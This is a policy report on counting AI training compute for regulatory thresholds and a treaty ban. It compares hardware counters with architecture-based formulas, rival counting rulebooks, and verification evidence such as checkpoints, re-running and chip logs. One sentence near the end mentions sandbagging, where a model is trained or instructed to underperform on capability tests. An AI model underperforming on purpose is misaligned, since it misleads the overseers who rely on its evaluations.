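They first tried this on matrix multiplications of known size, 500 for each combination of chip and number format. The raw readings were usually one or two percentage points too high. Chips process matrices in blocks of fixed size and fill any leftover space with zeros, so they perform some operations that no formula includes. For large matrices with convenient dimensions, this padding added 2–3% on average and at most about 9%. After they corrected for padding, at least 95% of the readings in every test were within two percentage points of the true value. For a run at 25%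 utilisation, though, an error of two percentage points is 8% of the total.

The results were less consistent for 608 real training jobs on H100s. The counters and the software gave almost the same average across all jobs, 25.0% and 25.1%, but they differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points on individual jobs. The overall averages matched because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, which would not help an inspector judging a single run. They agreed more closely on large jobs, with average differences below five points in every group of jobs using 768 chips or more.

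The worst disagreements came from faulty formulas in the training software. For one job on 288 chips, the software reported 54% utilisation, among the highest in the fleet, while the counters showed 26%. The model compressed its data before sending it to the experts, but the software counted the experts' work as if the data were still full size, which overstated the number of operations about threefold. Correcting the formula lowered utilisation to 18%, well below the counters' figure. In a second group of jobs, the model mixed several types of layer but the software counted them all as the same type, and it reported 24.5% utilisation while the counters showed 15.6%.

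Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the architecture where it can, because a hardware-based estimate usually requires guessing utilisation. Hardware counters remove the need to guess, and counting from the architecture may be the less accurate method for an unusual model. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware-based method for regulators because it works for any training technique and reveals less about the model.

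A careful model of the computation can still be accurate. *TokenJoule* (2026) predicts what a chip will do at each step, including how many operations it performs and how much data it moves. Across 151 test runs on models with up to 30 billion weights, the predictions differed from the chips' own counters by an average of 3.3% on Nvidia's older A100 and 6.6% on the H100. Those runs were short and involved few of the complications of frontier training.

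### Operations that the rule leaves out

Counters record everything the matrix units do, including work that a counting rule may exclude. The largest example is recomputation, in which developers save memory by running the forward pass again instead of storing its results. Full recomputation raises the count by a third, from six operations per weight per token to eight.

Pedersen and colleagues found that, for a video model training on 256 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, the software reported 26% utilisation and the counters 34%. Adding the repeated forward pass to the software's formula raised its figure to 33%. Both original figures were reasonable measurements of different things. Engineers call the software's original measure "model utilisation", because it covers only the operations the model mathematically requires, and the counters' measure "hardware utilisation".

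Unlike the Commission, the draft agreement does not exempt recomputation. It defines FLOP by "the number of mathematical operations done". A run that needs 8 × 10^23 operations without recomputation would perform about 1.07 × 10^24 with it. An inspector using the counters would therefore find a breach of the draft's limit that a developer using the standard formula would not. Padding raises the same question on a smaller scale, since multiplying by zero is still an operation.

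### Missing, averaged and mixed logs

Even Nvidia had utilisation figures for only about 20% of its own workloads on those clusters at the time of its review, because each team had to add the reporting to its own software.

Where detailed logs exist, they can be too large to review. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, hardware fails about every half hour, according to Erben and colleagues, who suggest letting developers submit averages instead. Averages can give the wrong total if the number of chips changes during a run. For example, a developer might use 10,000 chips at 30% utilisation for one month, then 4,000 chips at 50% for the next. Multiplying the average number of chips (7,000) by the average of the two utilisation figures (40%) over both months gives a total 12% too high, because the larger cluster was less efficient. The Commission's method avoids this error if the developer calculates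 each period separately and adds the results.

Chip failures themselves have little effect on utilisation. During the training of Llama 3, a chip failed about every three hours, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this reduced utilisation by about 1%.

Training compute is also harder to measure when a chip does two jobs at once. A chip might train one model while running another to answer users, and current tools can't measure utilisation separately for each program. If the two jobs use different number formats, it is also unclear which peak speed to use in the calculation. Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the faster format for everything, which could double the count for the job using the slower format. They think such sharing is rare in frontier training. Developers could avoid the problem by keeping training on separate chips, although moving data between the two groups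 of chips might slow the work down.

### Number formats

AI chips can store numbers in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's peak speed. The H100 can perform up to 1,978 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about twice its 16-bit speed. An inspector who used the 16-bit speed to estimate the operations in an 8-bit run, assuming the same utilisation, would count about half of them.

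Many training runs mix number formats. If half of a run's operations use 16 bits and half use 8 bits, the H100's effective peak is 1,319 trillion FLOP/s, because the 16-bit half takes twice as long. Using the simple average of the two speeds, 1,484 trillion, would make the total 12.5% too high. Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for this in a month of training on 6,144 GB200s that mixed three formats. After the adjustment, the counter and software measurements differed by no more than one percentage point on average.

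Lawmakers also have to decide whether operations in different number formats should count equally. The Commission counts them all the same, while the draft agreement uses the raw count or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Both rules give the same total for 8-bit training, because the raw count is higher, but they can differ when a run uses formats longer than 16 bits. For example, a run of 6 × 10^23 operations on 32-bit numbers counts as 6 × 10^23 FLOP under the Commission's rule. If each operation is equivalent to two 16-bit ones, the run counts as 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP under the draft and is illegal.

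This conflict would probably be uncommon, since large developers have mostly moved to 16-bit or shorter formats. Erben and colleagues report that 32-bit models perform only marginally better for the same number of operations, so an affected developer could switch to 16 bits with little loss in performance.

The draft's wording has a gap for training runs that mix long and short number formats. For example, a developer might perform 3.5 × 10^23 operations in 32 bits and 5 × 10^23 in 8 bits.

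| Method | 32-bit part | 8-bit part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain number of operations (the Commission's rule) | 3.5 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^23 | 8.5 × 10^23 |
| 16-bit equivalent | 7 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9.5 × 10^23 |
| Higher figure for each part | 7 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^24 |

If the draft compares the two totals for the whole run, the count is 9.5 × 10^23 and the run is lawful, but if it uses the higher figure for each operation, the run is over the limit. The draft also doesn't define which operations are equivalent. A 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit operations when measured by length, but could equal sixteen when measured by chip time, because the H100's ordinary cores perform one 32-bit operation per cycle for every sixteen 16-bit operations its matrix units perform.

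Very short formats raise a further problem. BitNet, an experimental design, stores each weight in a single bit and replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the six in the standard formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for such models, which they calculate by dividing six by BitNet's energy saving, a factor of about 38. But the Commission's rule counts an addition as an operation however little energy it takes. Their adjustment would reduce the count for a run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP to 1.6 × 10^23, and it is hard to reconcile with their own advice to count all operations equally.

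### Comparing the two methods

Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 23 models whose developers had published enough detail for both methods. On average, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They were closely correlated (R² of 0.897), but a strong correlation across models of very different sizes does not rule out large errors for individual models.

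They also cite a finding that the methods differ by at most a factor of two. It comes from Epoch AI's older guide, which compared the methods on a few models and found that the largest gap was a factor of 1.7. Two is better treated as a rule of thumb than as a ceiling, because the gap across the 23 models averaged 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.68, so some almost certainly differed by more than a factor of two.

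An inspector with full logs should be able to measure compute more accurately than these comparisons suggest, because the comparisons rely on published information, which is thin for many models. In Epoch AI's database, even estimates labelled "confident" have a 90% confidence range that extends a factor of three in each direction. For those labelled "speculative", including the estimate for GPT-4, the factor is 31. Drafters who choose a limit by comparing it with existing models often rely on such estimates.

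Averaging the two estimates narrows the gap, but the result can depend on the type of average. Erben and colleagues propose the geometric mean in their main text but the harmonic mean in their annex. The harmonic mean is always lower when the estimates differ. Suppose the architecture-based estimate is 8.5 × 10^23 and the hardware-based one is 1.4 times as high, at 1.19 × 10^24. The geometric mean is 1.006 × 10^24, just over the draft's limit, while the harmonic mean is 9.92 × 10^23, just under it. Neither average helps much if one estimate contains a mistake, because both combine the correct figure with the wrong one.

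### Random and systematic error

Some errors shrink when many measurements are averaged. An H100's clock speed changes constantly with temperature and power. It varied between about 1.2 and 1.56 billion cycles a second during one long calculation, so a single reading could be far from the average. Pedersen and colleagues tested the effect on a GB200 by taking a reading every 30 seconds for 50 minutes. The resulting utilisation figure was within about 0.2 percentage points of the one from readings taken every second. This kind of error is random, meaning it is as likely to be too high as too low. If 1,000 chips each have an independent random error of 10%, the error in their average is about 0.3%.

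Systematic error pushes every reading the same way, so more readings don't reduce it. A faulty formula that overstates utilisation by 10% on one chip will overstate it by 10% on all 1,000. Most of the large errors described above are systematic, including using the wrong peak speed, counting inactive weights and leaving out recomputation.

Both formulas multiply several quantities, so a percentage error in any one of them produces the same percentage error in the total. When the errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose the standard error is 2% for chip-hours, 5% for the effective peak speed of a mixed-format run, and 10% for utilisation (four percentage points on a figure of 40%). The combined standard error is then √(2² + 5² + 10²), or about 11%. That is well within the 30% margin the Commission allows, but for a run estimated at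 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP, one standard error either side gives a range from about 8.4 × 10^23 to 1.06 × 10^24.

Most of the combined error comes from utilisation. Removing the errors in chip-hours and peak speed would reduce the combined error only from 11% to 10%, whereas halving the error in utilisation would reduce it to about 7%. Better records of chip-hours would therefore improve the estimate little until someone has measured utilisation well.

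If the errors are not independent, they may all be in the same direction. Overestimates of 2%, 5% and 10% compound to an overestimate of about 18%. A developer close to the limit would have an interest in choosing the lower figure whenever a judgement is needed, and an inspector from a rival state might choose the higher one. Each choice could be defensible, but the errors would no longer tend to cancel.

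Comparing the two methods is a good way to find systematic errors, and the Nvidia engineers discovered both faulty formulas this way. It works only for mistakes that affect one method more than the other. If a developer's logs leave out a week of training, the token count and the chip-hours will both be too low, and the two estimates will still agree.

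## How far apart can two honest counts of one model be, and does the gap matter?

Two parties who accept the same complete logs could still reach very different totals for one model, because rulebooks differ on what to include. Suppose a treaty sets its limit at 10^25 FLOP, the same as the EU's threshold. A developer trains a large teacher model, uses it to write synthetic text, and keeps a fifth of the text. The developer then abandons one pre-training run, completes another, and finishes with reinforcement learning.

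The table applies three sets of rules to this invented model. Erben and colleagues wrote the first for the EU's Joint Research Centre, and the second comes from the European Commission's guidelines (2025). *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes the third and broadest, which counts all the compute a developer uses on a project. Figures are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the limit is 10.

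| Computation | Amount | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Reinforcement learning: weight updates | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reinforcement learning: attempts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reusable synthetic text, kept | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Reusable synthetic text, discarded | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
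| Abandoned run | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Training the teacher | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| **Total** | | **9.5** | **11.0** | **32.5** |
| Result | | 5% under | 10% over | More than three times the limit |

The highest total is 3.4 times the lowest. The first two counts are much closer together, and both are based on interpretations of the same article of the law, but they fall on opposite sides of the limit.

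### One rulebook, several totals

The count can also vary under a single rulebook. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer could lower the total by 1.5, to 9.5, by publishing its synthetic text. If it classed the discarded text as a failed experiment instead, the total would be 9.8. The guidelines don't mention abandoned runs, and an inspector who refused to exempt this one would get 12.5.

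Casper and colleagues exempt resources that a developer gets free from others. If the teacher were another company's public model, its training would not count and the total would fall from 32.5 to 12.5, even though the student could have the same weights. Casper and colleagues would also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers have no reason to skimp on it. Erben and colleagues advise against judging techniques by their purpose, because safety training can also make a model more capable.

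The framework by Erben and colleagues has a looser provision, which lets developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of total training compute. Reinforcement learning accounts for 16% of the 9.5 in the example, so the developer might report only the 8.0 from pre-training. Both figures are lawful, so the omission makes no difference here. But a developer could declare 10 for a model with a true total of just under 12.5, because the reported part need only be more than 80% of the whole. The authority may ask for any technique to be counted explicitly, but it would first have to know which techniques to ask about.

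### Is a small gap just noise?

Erben and colleagues chose 20% because it is roughly the error that remains after averaging the results of the two ways of measuring compute. They argue that errors of this size are tolerable because compute thresholds concern orders of magnitude. They note that even doubling the count would only turn a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP into one of 4 × 10^25. But both figures are above the EU's threshold, and doubling a count of 8 × 10^24 would move a run from below the threshold to above it.

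How often this happens depends on how many runs are close to the line. Suppose a hundred models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and all have the same mix of components as the invented model. Switching from the first rulebook to the second would move only two of them across the line, while switching from the first to the third would move eighteen.

A ban would change that distribution. A developer that wants a better model can cross a reporting threshold if it does the paperwork, but under a ban it has to stay below the limit. The developers with the most chips would therefore all aim for the largest lawful run. Many of their models would land in the last few per cent below the limit, where the choice of counting rule determines whether a run is legal.

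The difference in ability between 9.5 and 11 is probably tiny. If the extra operations improved the model as much as ordinary pre-training does, the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use would predict about 2% less error, only around twice the random variation between runs. By one estimate, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year. At that rate, developers would make up the same difference in about seven weeks, and the difference between 9.5 and 32.5 in thirteen months.

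Critics of precision are right that a 16% gap matters little for safety, but a treaty body would still have to decide whether a state had violated the treaty. Under the MIRI draft, which has no tolerance, the count of 11 would be a breach and trigger the presumption that the developer was trying to build superintelligence.

Adjusting the limit cannot make the three rules equivalent, because the ratio between their counts varies from model to model. Suppose a second developer uses 10.5 × 10^24 FLOP only to pre-train a model on human writing. The count is 10.5 × 10^24 under all three rules. With the limit at 10 × 10^24, the rules of Erben and colleagues would make this model illegal and the first one lawful. The broadest rules, with the limit raised to 20 × 10^24 to compensate, would do the reverse. The choice of rule therefore affects which developers may proceed, and negotiators would probably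 know which choice favoured their own companies.

### The American dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

In late 2026, US lawmakers were arguing over where to set a compute threshold. In October, *Politico* published a leaked draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers (Hashim, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026). The draft treated models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). This threshold matches the EU's and is a tenth of the one in California's and New York's laws.

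David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the next day that some of the ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. On November 30, he argued that compliance costs would fall hardest on smaller developers, while the large laboratories could absorb them. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

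Whether a model falls below a threshold of 10^26 depends partly on the counting rule. If every figure for the invented model were ten times larger, the model would be below 10^26 under the rules of Erben and colleagues and above it under the Commission's. Any model with the same mix of components that exceeds about 2.9 × 10^25 on the narrowest count would exceed 10^26 on the broadest.

Sacks's objection doesn't depend on the counting rule in the same way. A factor of 100 is far larger than the factor of 3.4 between the rulebooks, so a company at the frontier would be over 10^25 under either one. His prediction about smaller companies is also plausible. If their training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, as frontier pre-training has, a company now at 10^24 would reach 10^25 in about eighteen months.

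Erben and colleagues had already recommended that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26, because 10^25 would catch older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Their forecasts of how many models would have passed 10^25 by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, which suggests how hard it is to plan a regulator's workload. They also suggest tying the threshold to the frontier, for instance by keeping it at a tenth of the largest known run, which gives 10^26 with leading models at 10^27.

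This reasoning doesn't apply to a treaty ban. Raising a threshold as the frontier advances keeps a regulator's list short, but raising a ban's threshold in the same way would permit the growth the ban was meant to stop.

The leaked bill used its threshold to decide which developers faced extra duties. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Under such a law, a developer that counted 11 instead of 9.5 would face the extra duties, but the higher count would not make its model illegal. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that AI safety advocates attacked the bill for making a dangerous model harder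 to stop, and that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

### Does compute predict danger?

Arguing over a few per cent makes more sense if models above the threshold are reliably more dangerous than models below it. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, disputed that they are in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). In Erben and colleagues' summary, she argues that small models increasingly outperform larger ones and that training compute leaves out much of what makes a model capable, including data quality. She also found no clear scientific justification for either 10^25 or 10^26 as a threshold.

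Erben and colleagues accept that better algorithms will let smaller models catch up, but reply that the Commission can designate a dangerous small model on other grounds and that regulators can move the threshold as methods improve. They would use the threshold only to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models, which requires a rough ranking rather than an exact measure of risk.

That is a good answer for the EU, but only part of it works for a treaty. The MIRI draft's technical body could lower the limit, and it could pause a declared run if the model showed worrying abilities. But there is no similar remedy for a harmless model just above the limit, unless the technical body grants an exception.

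The 2025 article by Epoch AI and writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter makes the more specific criticism that an operation used for reasoning training can add far more ability than one used for pre-training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% on a 2024 high-school mathematics competition before reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps of it, which took about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. The developer of the invented model could cut pre-training from 8.0 to 6.5 and double reinforcement learning from 1.5 to 3.0. The total would still be 9.5, but the model might reason considerably better.

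The article argues that periodically lowering the threshold to account for more efficient pre-training probably won't be enough when the whole training process is changing, because nobody knows how much each stage contributes or how the stages interact. For example, Moonshot used models to generate entire practice environments for Kimi K2, including tools, tasks and marking schemes, and existing rules don't clearly cover the compute used to generate them.

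Some gains in ability come after training, so the compute count doesn't include them. OpenAI's o3 performed much better when it could use tools, and Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model better at programming by connecting it to other software. The writers still see a use for compute metrics, partly because the most advanced abilities will probably keep appearing in the models with the largest budgets.

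A model can also do better by generating more text before it answers, which is called inference scaling. Toby Ord, a philosopher, has argued that this could undermine training thresholds, since a developer could train a modest model and use a lot of compute to run it. Ruiloba Portilla tested the idea on published benchmark results. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, the science test, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens, while the larger ones needed about 111,000.

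He estimates that cutting training compute tenfold requires about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude). His own token counts give a factor of about 14. Both figures are within the range of 10 to 100 that earlier research estimated.

The substitution has limits. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores levelled off after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute did better at every token budget. The substitution also worked less well on difficult tasks. When he compared two OpenAI models released together, the one with nine times the training compute gained about five times as much from each additional token on a scientific programming test. On easier tests, the smaller model gained as much or more. On some tasks, a model trained just below a treaty limit might therefore match one trained with ten times as much compute, but he found little support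 for the fear that it could match one trained with a thousand times as much.

Ord's other argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that a developer could let a model reason at length, use the results to train a better model of the same size, and repeat the process. Ruiloba Portilla found no direct evidence of companies doing this, but the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of AI tests had been falling by a median factor of 73 a year, which makes such data much cheaper to produce. If the reasoning text is reusable, the Commission would count the compute used to generate it, including text that was discarded, while Erben and colleagues would count none of it. The choice of counting rule therefore affects how well compute works as a warning in this case.

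Measuring ability directly would avoid some of these problems, but test scores depend on how the examiner phrases the questions. A developer can also train or instruct a model to underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. And under a benchmark limit, a developer could not know in advance whether a training run would be legal.

If compute is only a rough guide to danger, a more elaborate count may not be worth the extra effort. Including teacher models and failed runs would cover more of the work behind a model, but would still miss tools and inference and make the total harder to predict. A ban needs a figure that a developer and an inspector can both calculate before the run starts. That favours a fairly narrow rule with a cautious limit, plus separate restrictions on the largest loopholes, such as distillation from a banned teacher model.

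### Would another unit be easier to count?

Chip-hours look like the simplest replacement. Cloud companies already record them for billing, along with the type of chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates these records as usable now. Researchers have proposed that providers warn a customer who reaches a set fraction of a threshold, which wouldn't require seeing any code or data. But one provider's records don't show what a customer does on its own machines or with another provider.

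A limit in chip-hours would also remove the need to estimate utilisation, the largest source of measurement error. At 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. But with the same allowance, a developer could perform 5 × 10^24 operations at 20% utilisation or 1.5 × 10^25 at 60%. Developers would have a strong reason to become more efficient, and the treaty would need a conversion rate for every new chip.

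Changing the unit could reverse the result for the invented model. Assume its chips ran at 40% utilisation for pre-training and weight updates but only 10% while generating attempts.

| Computation | Operations (10^24 FLOP) | H100-hours (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| Weight updates | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Attempts | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Total | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| Limit | 10 | 7.0 |

The attempts account for 9% of the operations but 30% of the chip-hours. The same training is 5% under a limit in FLOP but more than 20% over the equivalent limit in chip-hours. The parties would still have to decide whether to count hours spent on synthetic text, failed runs and teacher models.

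Measuring cluster size avoids those questions, because an inspector only has to count chips and look up their speed. Alongside its limit on total operations, President Biden's executive order required reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with fast network connections, or about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. But a smaller cluster can do the same work by running for longer. A developer with 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would pass 10^25 FLOP in about a month. It could also split the training between several clusters. A cap on cluster size therefore works best for limiting how fast anyone can train outside monitored facilities, which is how the MIRI draft uses its limit of sixteen H100s.

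Cost has the advantage that companies already keep audited accounts. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million. They consider a cost threshold feasible but see little benefit in it, because there is no standard for whether to include salaries and experiments. They also use an estimate that computing gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 a year. At that rate, $7 million would buy about 4.5 times as many operations after five years, so a fixed dollar limit would gradually loosen.

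The disagreement over what to include would also remain. At the same price, the invented model cost about $7 million under the narrowest rulebook and $23 million under the broadest. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million, not counting the cost of training its teacher model.

One proposal is to set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would be enough to trigger a law's requirements. A developer can reduce its spending by having models write its training data, or reduce its compute by paying people to write it, but reducing both would be harder. Cost records can also fill gaps in compute records. A company that buys answers from another firm's closed model may not know how many operations they took, but it has an invoice showing what it paid.

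An invoice is weaker evidence in a dispute between states, because a government that owns both the laboratory and the chip supplier can set the price the supplier charges the laboratory. A cost limit would therefore restrict a private company renting chips at market rates more than it would restrict a state programme.

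## What evidence could an expert body use to settle a contested count?

Suppose a developer rents 1,600 H100s for twenty days and declares the finished run at 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP, under a limit of 10^24. A rival state puts it at 1.09 × 10^24. To decide who is right, a treaty's technical body could ask for several kinds of evidence, listed here from the easiest to obtain to the most intrusive.

| Evidence | What it helps to establish | What the developer reveals | Available now? |
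|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two estimates | Whether the total contains a gross mistake | Model size, amount of data, utilisation | Yes |
| Itemised account | Which computation belongs in the count | Stages and methods of training | Yes, if the developer kept records |
| Cloud provider's records | Number of chips and hours | Scale and timing of its projects | Yes |
| Electricity use | Whether the chips were busy | Activity at the site | Only as a rough check |
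| Checkpoints | Number of weights, starting point | The model itself | Yes |
| Re-running samples of training | Operations per step, and their purpose | Weights, code and data | Not between rivals |
| Logs kept on the chips | Operations performed | Possibly little beyond the total | Not in a form a rival could trust |

### Estimates and accounts

Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten between the architecture-based and hardware-based estimates as evidence of non-compliance. That test is too loose near a limit. A developer with false chip records could report 9 × 10^23 FLOP and still pass, even if the estimate from its model's size and data was 8 × 10^24. Both estimates also rely on the developer's own information, so the comparison would not detect a developer who falsified both consistently.

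A regulator could instead estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, which requires no secret information. But at the rate algorithms have been improving, a developer whose methods were a year ahead of everyone else's would appear to have used about three times as much compute as it did. This method could expose gross under-reporting, but it couldn't settle a dispute over 17%.

An itemised account is more useful, especially when the two sides disagree about the counting rule. It would list each stage of training with its chips, hours, utilisation, formula and assumptions. Erben and colleagues also want diagrams of how data moves between stages, and they cite Meta's paper on Llama 3 as an example of the detail required, although the paper lacks full information about the dataset. The technical body could recalculate the total under any counting rule by adding or removing lines.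 It could also see which line contributed most of the uncertainty and ask for better evidence on it, much as reviewers of national greenhouse gas figures do.

The European Commission asks for less when a developer notifies it of a large model. The developer gives one total, to two significant figures, and describes how it reached that total. At that precision, a total just above the EU's threshold, such as 1.04 × 10^25, rounds to 1.0 × 10^25, which is not above it. A treaty ban would need totals to at least three significant figures.

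### Why hardware records usually give only an upper bound

In the example, the cloud provider's bills would confirm that the developer paid for 768,000 H100-hours, but not how many of those hours went to training. At peak speed, the chips could have performed 2.7 × 10^24 operations in that time. The rival state assumes that the chips trained the model for all twenty days at 40% utilisation, which gives 1.09 × 10^24. The developer accepts the 40% but replies that training took seventeen days, and that the chips spent the other three testing the model and answering users.

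Billing records can clear a developer completely only if all the chip time it rented was too little for a breach. An H100 running at its peak 16-bit speed would need about 280,000 hours to perform 10^24 operations, or about half that with 8-bit numbers. If the developer rented more time than that, the records show only what it could have done. They are also weaker evidence when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company.

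Software can help identify what rented chips were used for. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested them on developers who disguise their work.

Better hardware logs would replace the assumed utilisation with a measured one, but they would not show what each operation was for. A chip does the same kind of arithmetic in a forward pass whether it is generating attempts for reinforcement learning, testing a finished model or answering a customer. The first probably counts under the European Commission's rules, and the other two do not. The logs may not separate the operations of two jobs that share a chip, which is one reason Erben and colleagues advise against rules that exclude particular techniques.

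A technical body could also start from the hardware total and subtract only the work the developer can document. In the example, the dispute would then be about what 1,600 chips did for three days.

### Electricity use

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates a 10-megawatt facility with about 10,000 H100s, or one kilowatt per chip. At that rate, the cluster in the example would use about 770 megawatt-hours in twenty days. If the meter recorded much less, the chips were probably off or idle some of the time, which would support a lower count.

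Estimating operations from electricity use adds a large error. Chips waiting for data still draw power, so a run at 40% utilisation may use nearly as much electricity as one at 45%, and that difference in utilisation alone changes the count by an eighth. An expert body also can't tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, using facility meters. Ansari notes that no published study has measured how often power-based detection raises a false alarm.

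Baker and colleagues propose placing sensors closer to the chips. Inspectors would check whether a declared job ran suspiciously slowly, used more power than it needed, or drew power in an unexpected pattern. One sensor per chip would give the smallest error but cost more than one per rack. Even so, they think external monitoring suits agreements where significant error is acceptable, so it would be a poor way to decide a case near the limit.

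### Checkpoints and re-running

A checkpoint shows exactly how many weights the model has, which fixes one term of the architecture-based estimate. The first checkpoint also helps show whether the run started from random weights or from an existing model. Checkpoints don't establish how many tokens the developer used, because the developer could have altered the step count stored in the file.

Inspectors can check a developer's compute count by re-running parts of the training. They load one checkpoint, follow the declared code and data, and see whether the result approximately matches the next checkpoint. If the log records 1,000 steps between the two but the developer actually took 1,500, the results should not match. Inspectors can also count the operations in the segment and see what each was for, so this method can help with disputes over both measurement and definitions.

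Inspectors could re-run a random sample of segments instead of the whole training run. Suppose the developer divides the run into 1,000 segments and falsifies 50. If re-running a false segment always exposes it, checking 60 segments at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. If only ten are false, inspectors would have to check about 260 for the same chance, which is more than a quarter of the run.

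Inspectors can check declared work by re-running it, but this can't show that the chips did nothing else. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting" as a way to fill this gap. The data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do, inspectors verify the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. A dishonest developer could try to account for the missing hours by fabricating records of training. Baker and colleagues say that inspectors would need further tests to detect these.

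The main obstacle to re-running training is secrecy, since inspectors need the weights, the code and the data. Baker and colleagues propose using a small cluster that both sides trust. The inspecting state would supply and secure the chips, while the inspected state would control what information left the building. Scher and Thiergart say mutually trusted computing infrastructure would be hard to achieve. Only three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include re-running, and the MIRI draft is one of the three.

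The draft by Scher and colleagues makes the secrecy problem worse. It lets the technical body request checkpoints, including the final model, but Article X requires that body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China, unfiltered. A Chinese developer that handed over its weights to prove its count might therefore be giving them to the American government. The draft also requires the technical body to protect commercial secrets, but it doesn't explain how to reconcile that duty with Article X.

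### Logs kept on the chips

The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but a rival state would have little reason to trust the readings. Ansari points out that the counters were designed for debugging and can be accessed through the chip's firmware, so they offer little protection against tampering.

Baker and colleagues describe chips that would sign a certificate recording which code and data produced a model. A limited version exists, but a treaty would need chips that also stopped their owner from deleting certificates. The chips would have to withstand attacks by a state that kept them in its own buildings, but individual researchers with small budgets have broken leading companies' security features.

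Estimates of the wait vary. Ansari cites 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread use. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one type of secure add-on processor in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Until such hardware exists, a technical body would have to rely on inspectors being present, as the draft does.

### Telling error from under-reporting

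A series of low figures might prove dishonesty, though a single one doesn't. Honest random errors fall on both sides of the true value. If inspectors recounted twelve of a developer's runs and found every declaration too low, the odds of that by chance would be 1 in 4,096.

The relevant evidence is the difference between each declaration and a later, independent count. A declaration close to the limit is not suspicious in itself, since honest developers would aim there too.

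Even a consistent difference may have an innocent cause, such as a faulty formula that leaves out the same operations every time. Inspectors could test for this by checking the developer's smaller runs. A faulty formula should understate a run of 10^23 FLOP by about the same percentage as a similar run of 9.5 × 10^23. If the developer's figures are accurate for small runs and 10% too low only near the limit, deliberate under-reporting is more likely.

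Itemised accounts also show whether a developer changed its assumptions. A developer that has always assumed 45% utilisation but switches to 38% for its largest run should be able to justify the change with measurements. Its pre-run declaration is also useful, because the developer had to commit to a method before it knew the total.

### Procedures in the draft agreement and the EU

Article IV of the draft requires the developer to give the technical body supervised access to all the training data, and refusing sufficient access is grounds for blocking the run. The technical body also approves a set of small changes that the developer may make during training. The developer reports each change when it happens, so inspectors have a record to compare with the final count.

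If another state disputes the count, Article XI requires it to notify the developer's government, the head of the technical body and the Executive Council. The government must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. If this does not resolve the dispute, the complaining state can take it to the Council, which may ask the technical body to gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.

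The complaining state may also request a challenge inspection. If the Council agrees, the inspected state must give access within 24 hours to inspectors approved by both sides. Each state can face at most 20 such inspections a year.

The Council's consensus rule weakens this procedure because either of the two initial members could block an inspection of its own facilities, and probably also a finding against itself. The technical body can recommend an answer but can't make a binding finding about the count. The draft doesn't specify a standard of proof either.

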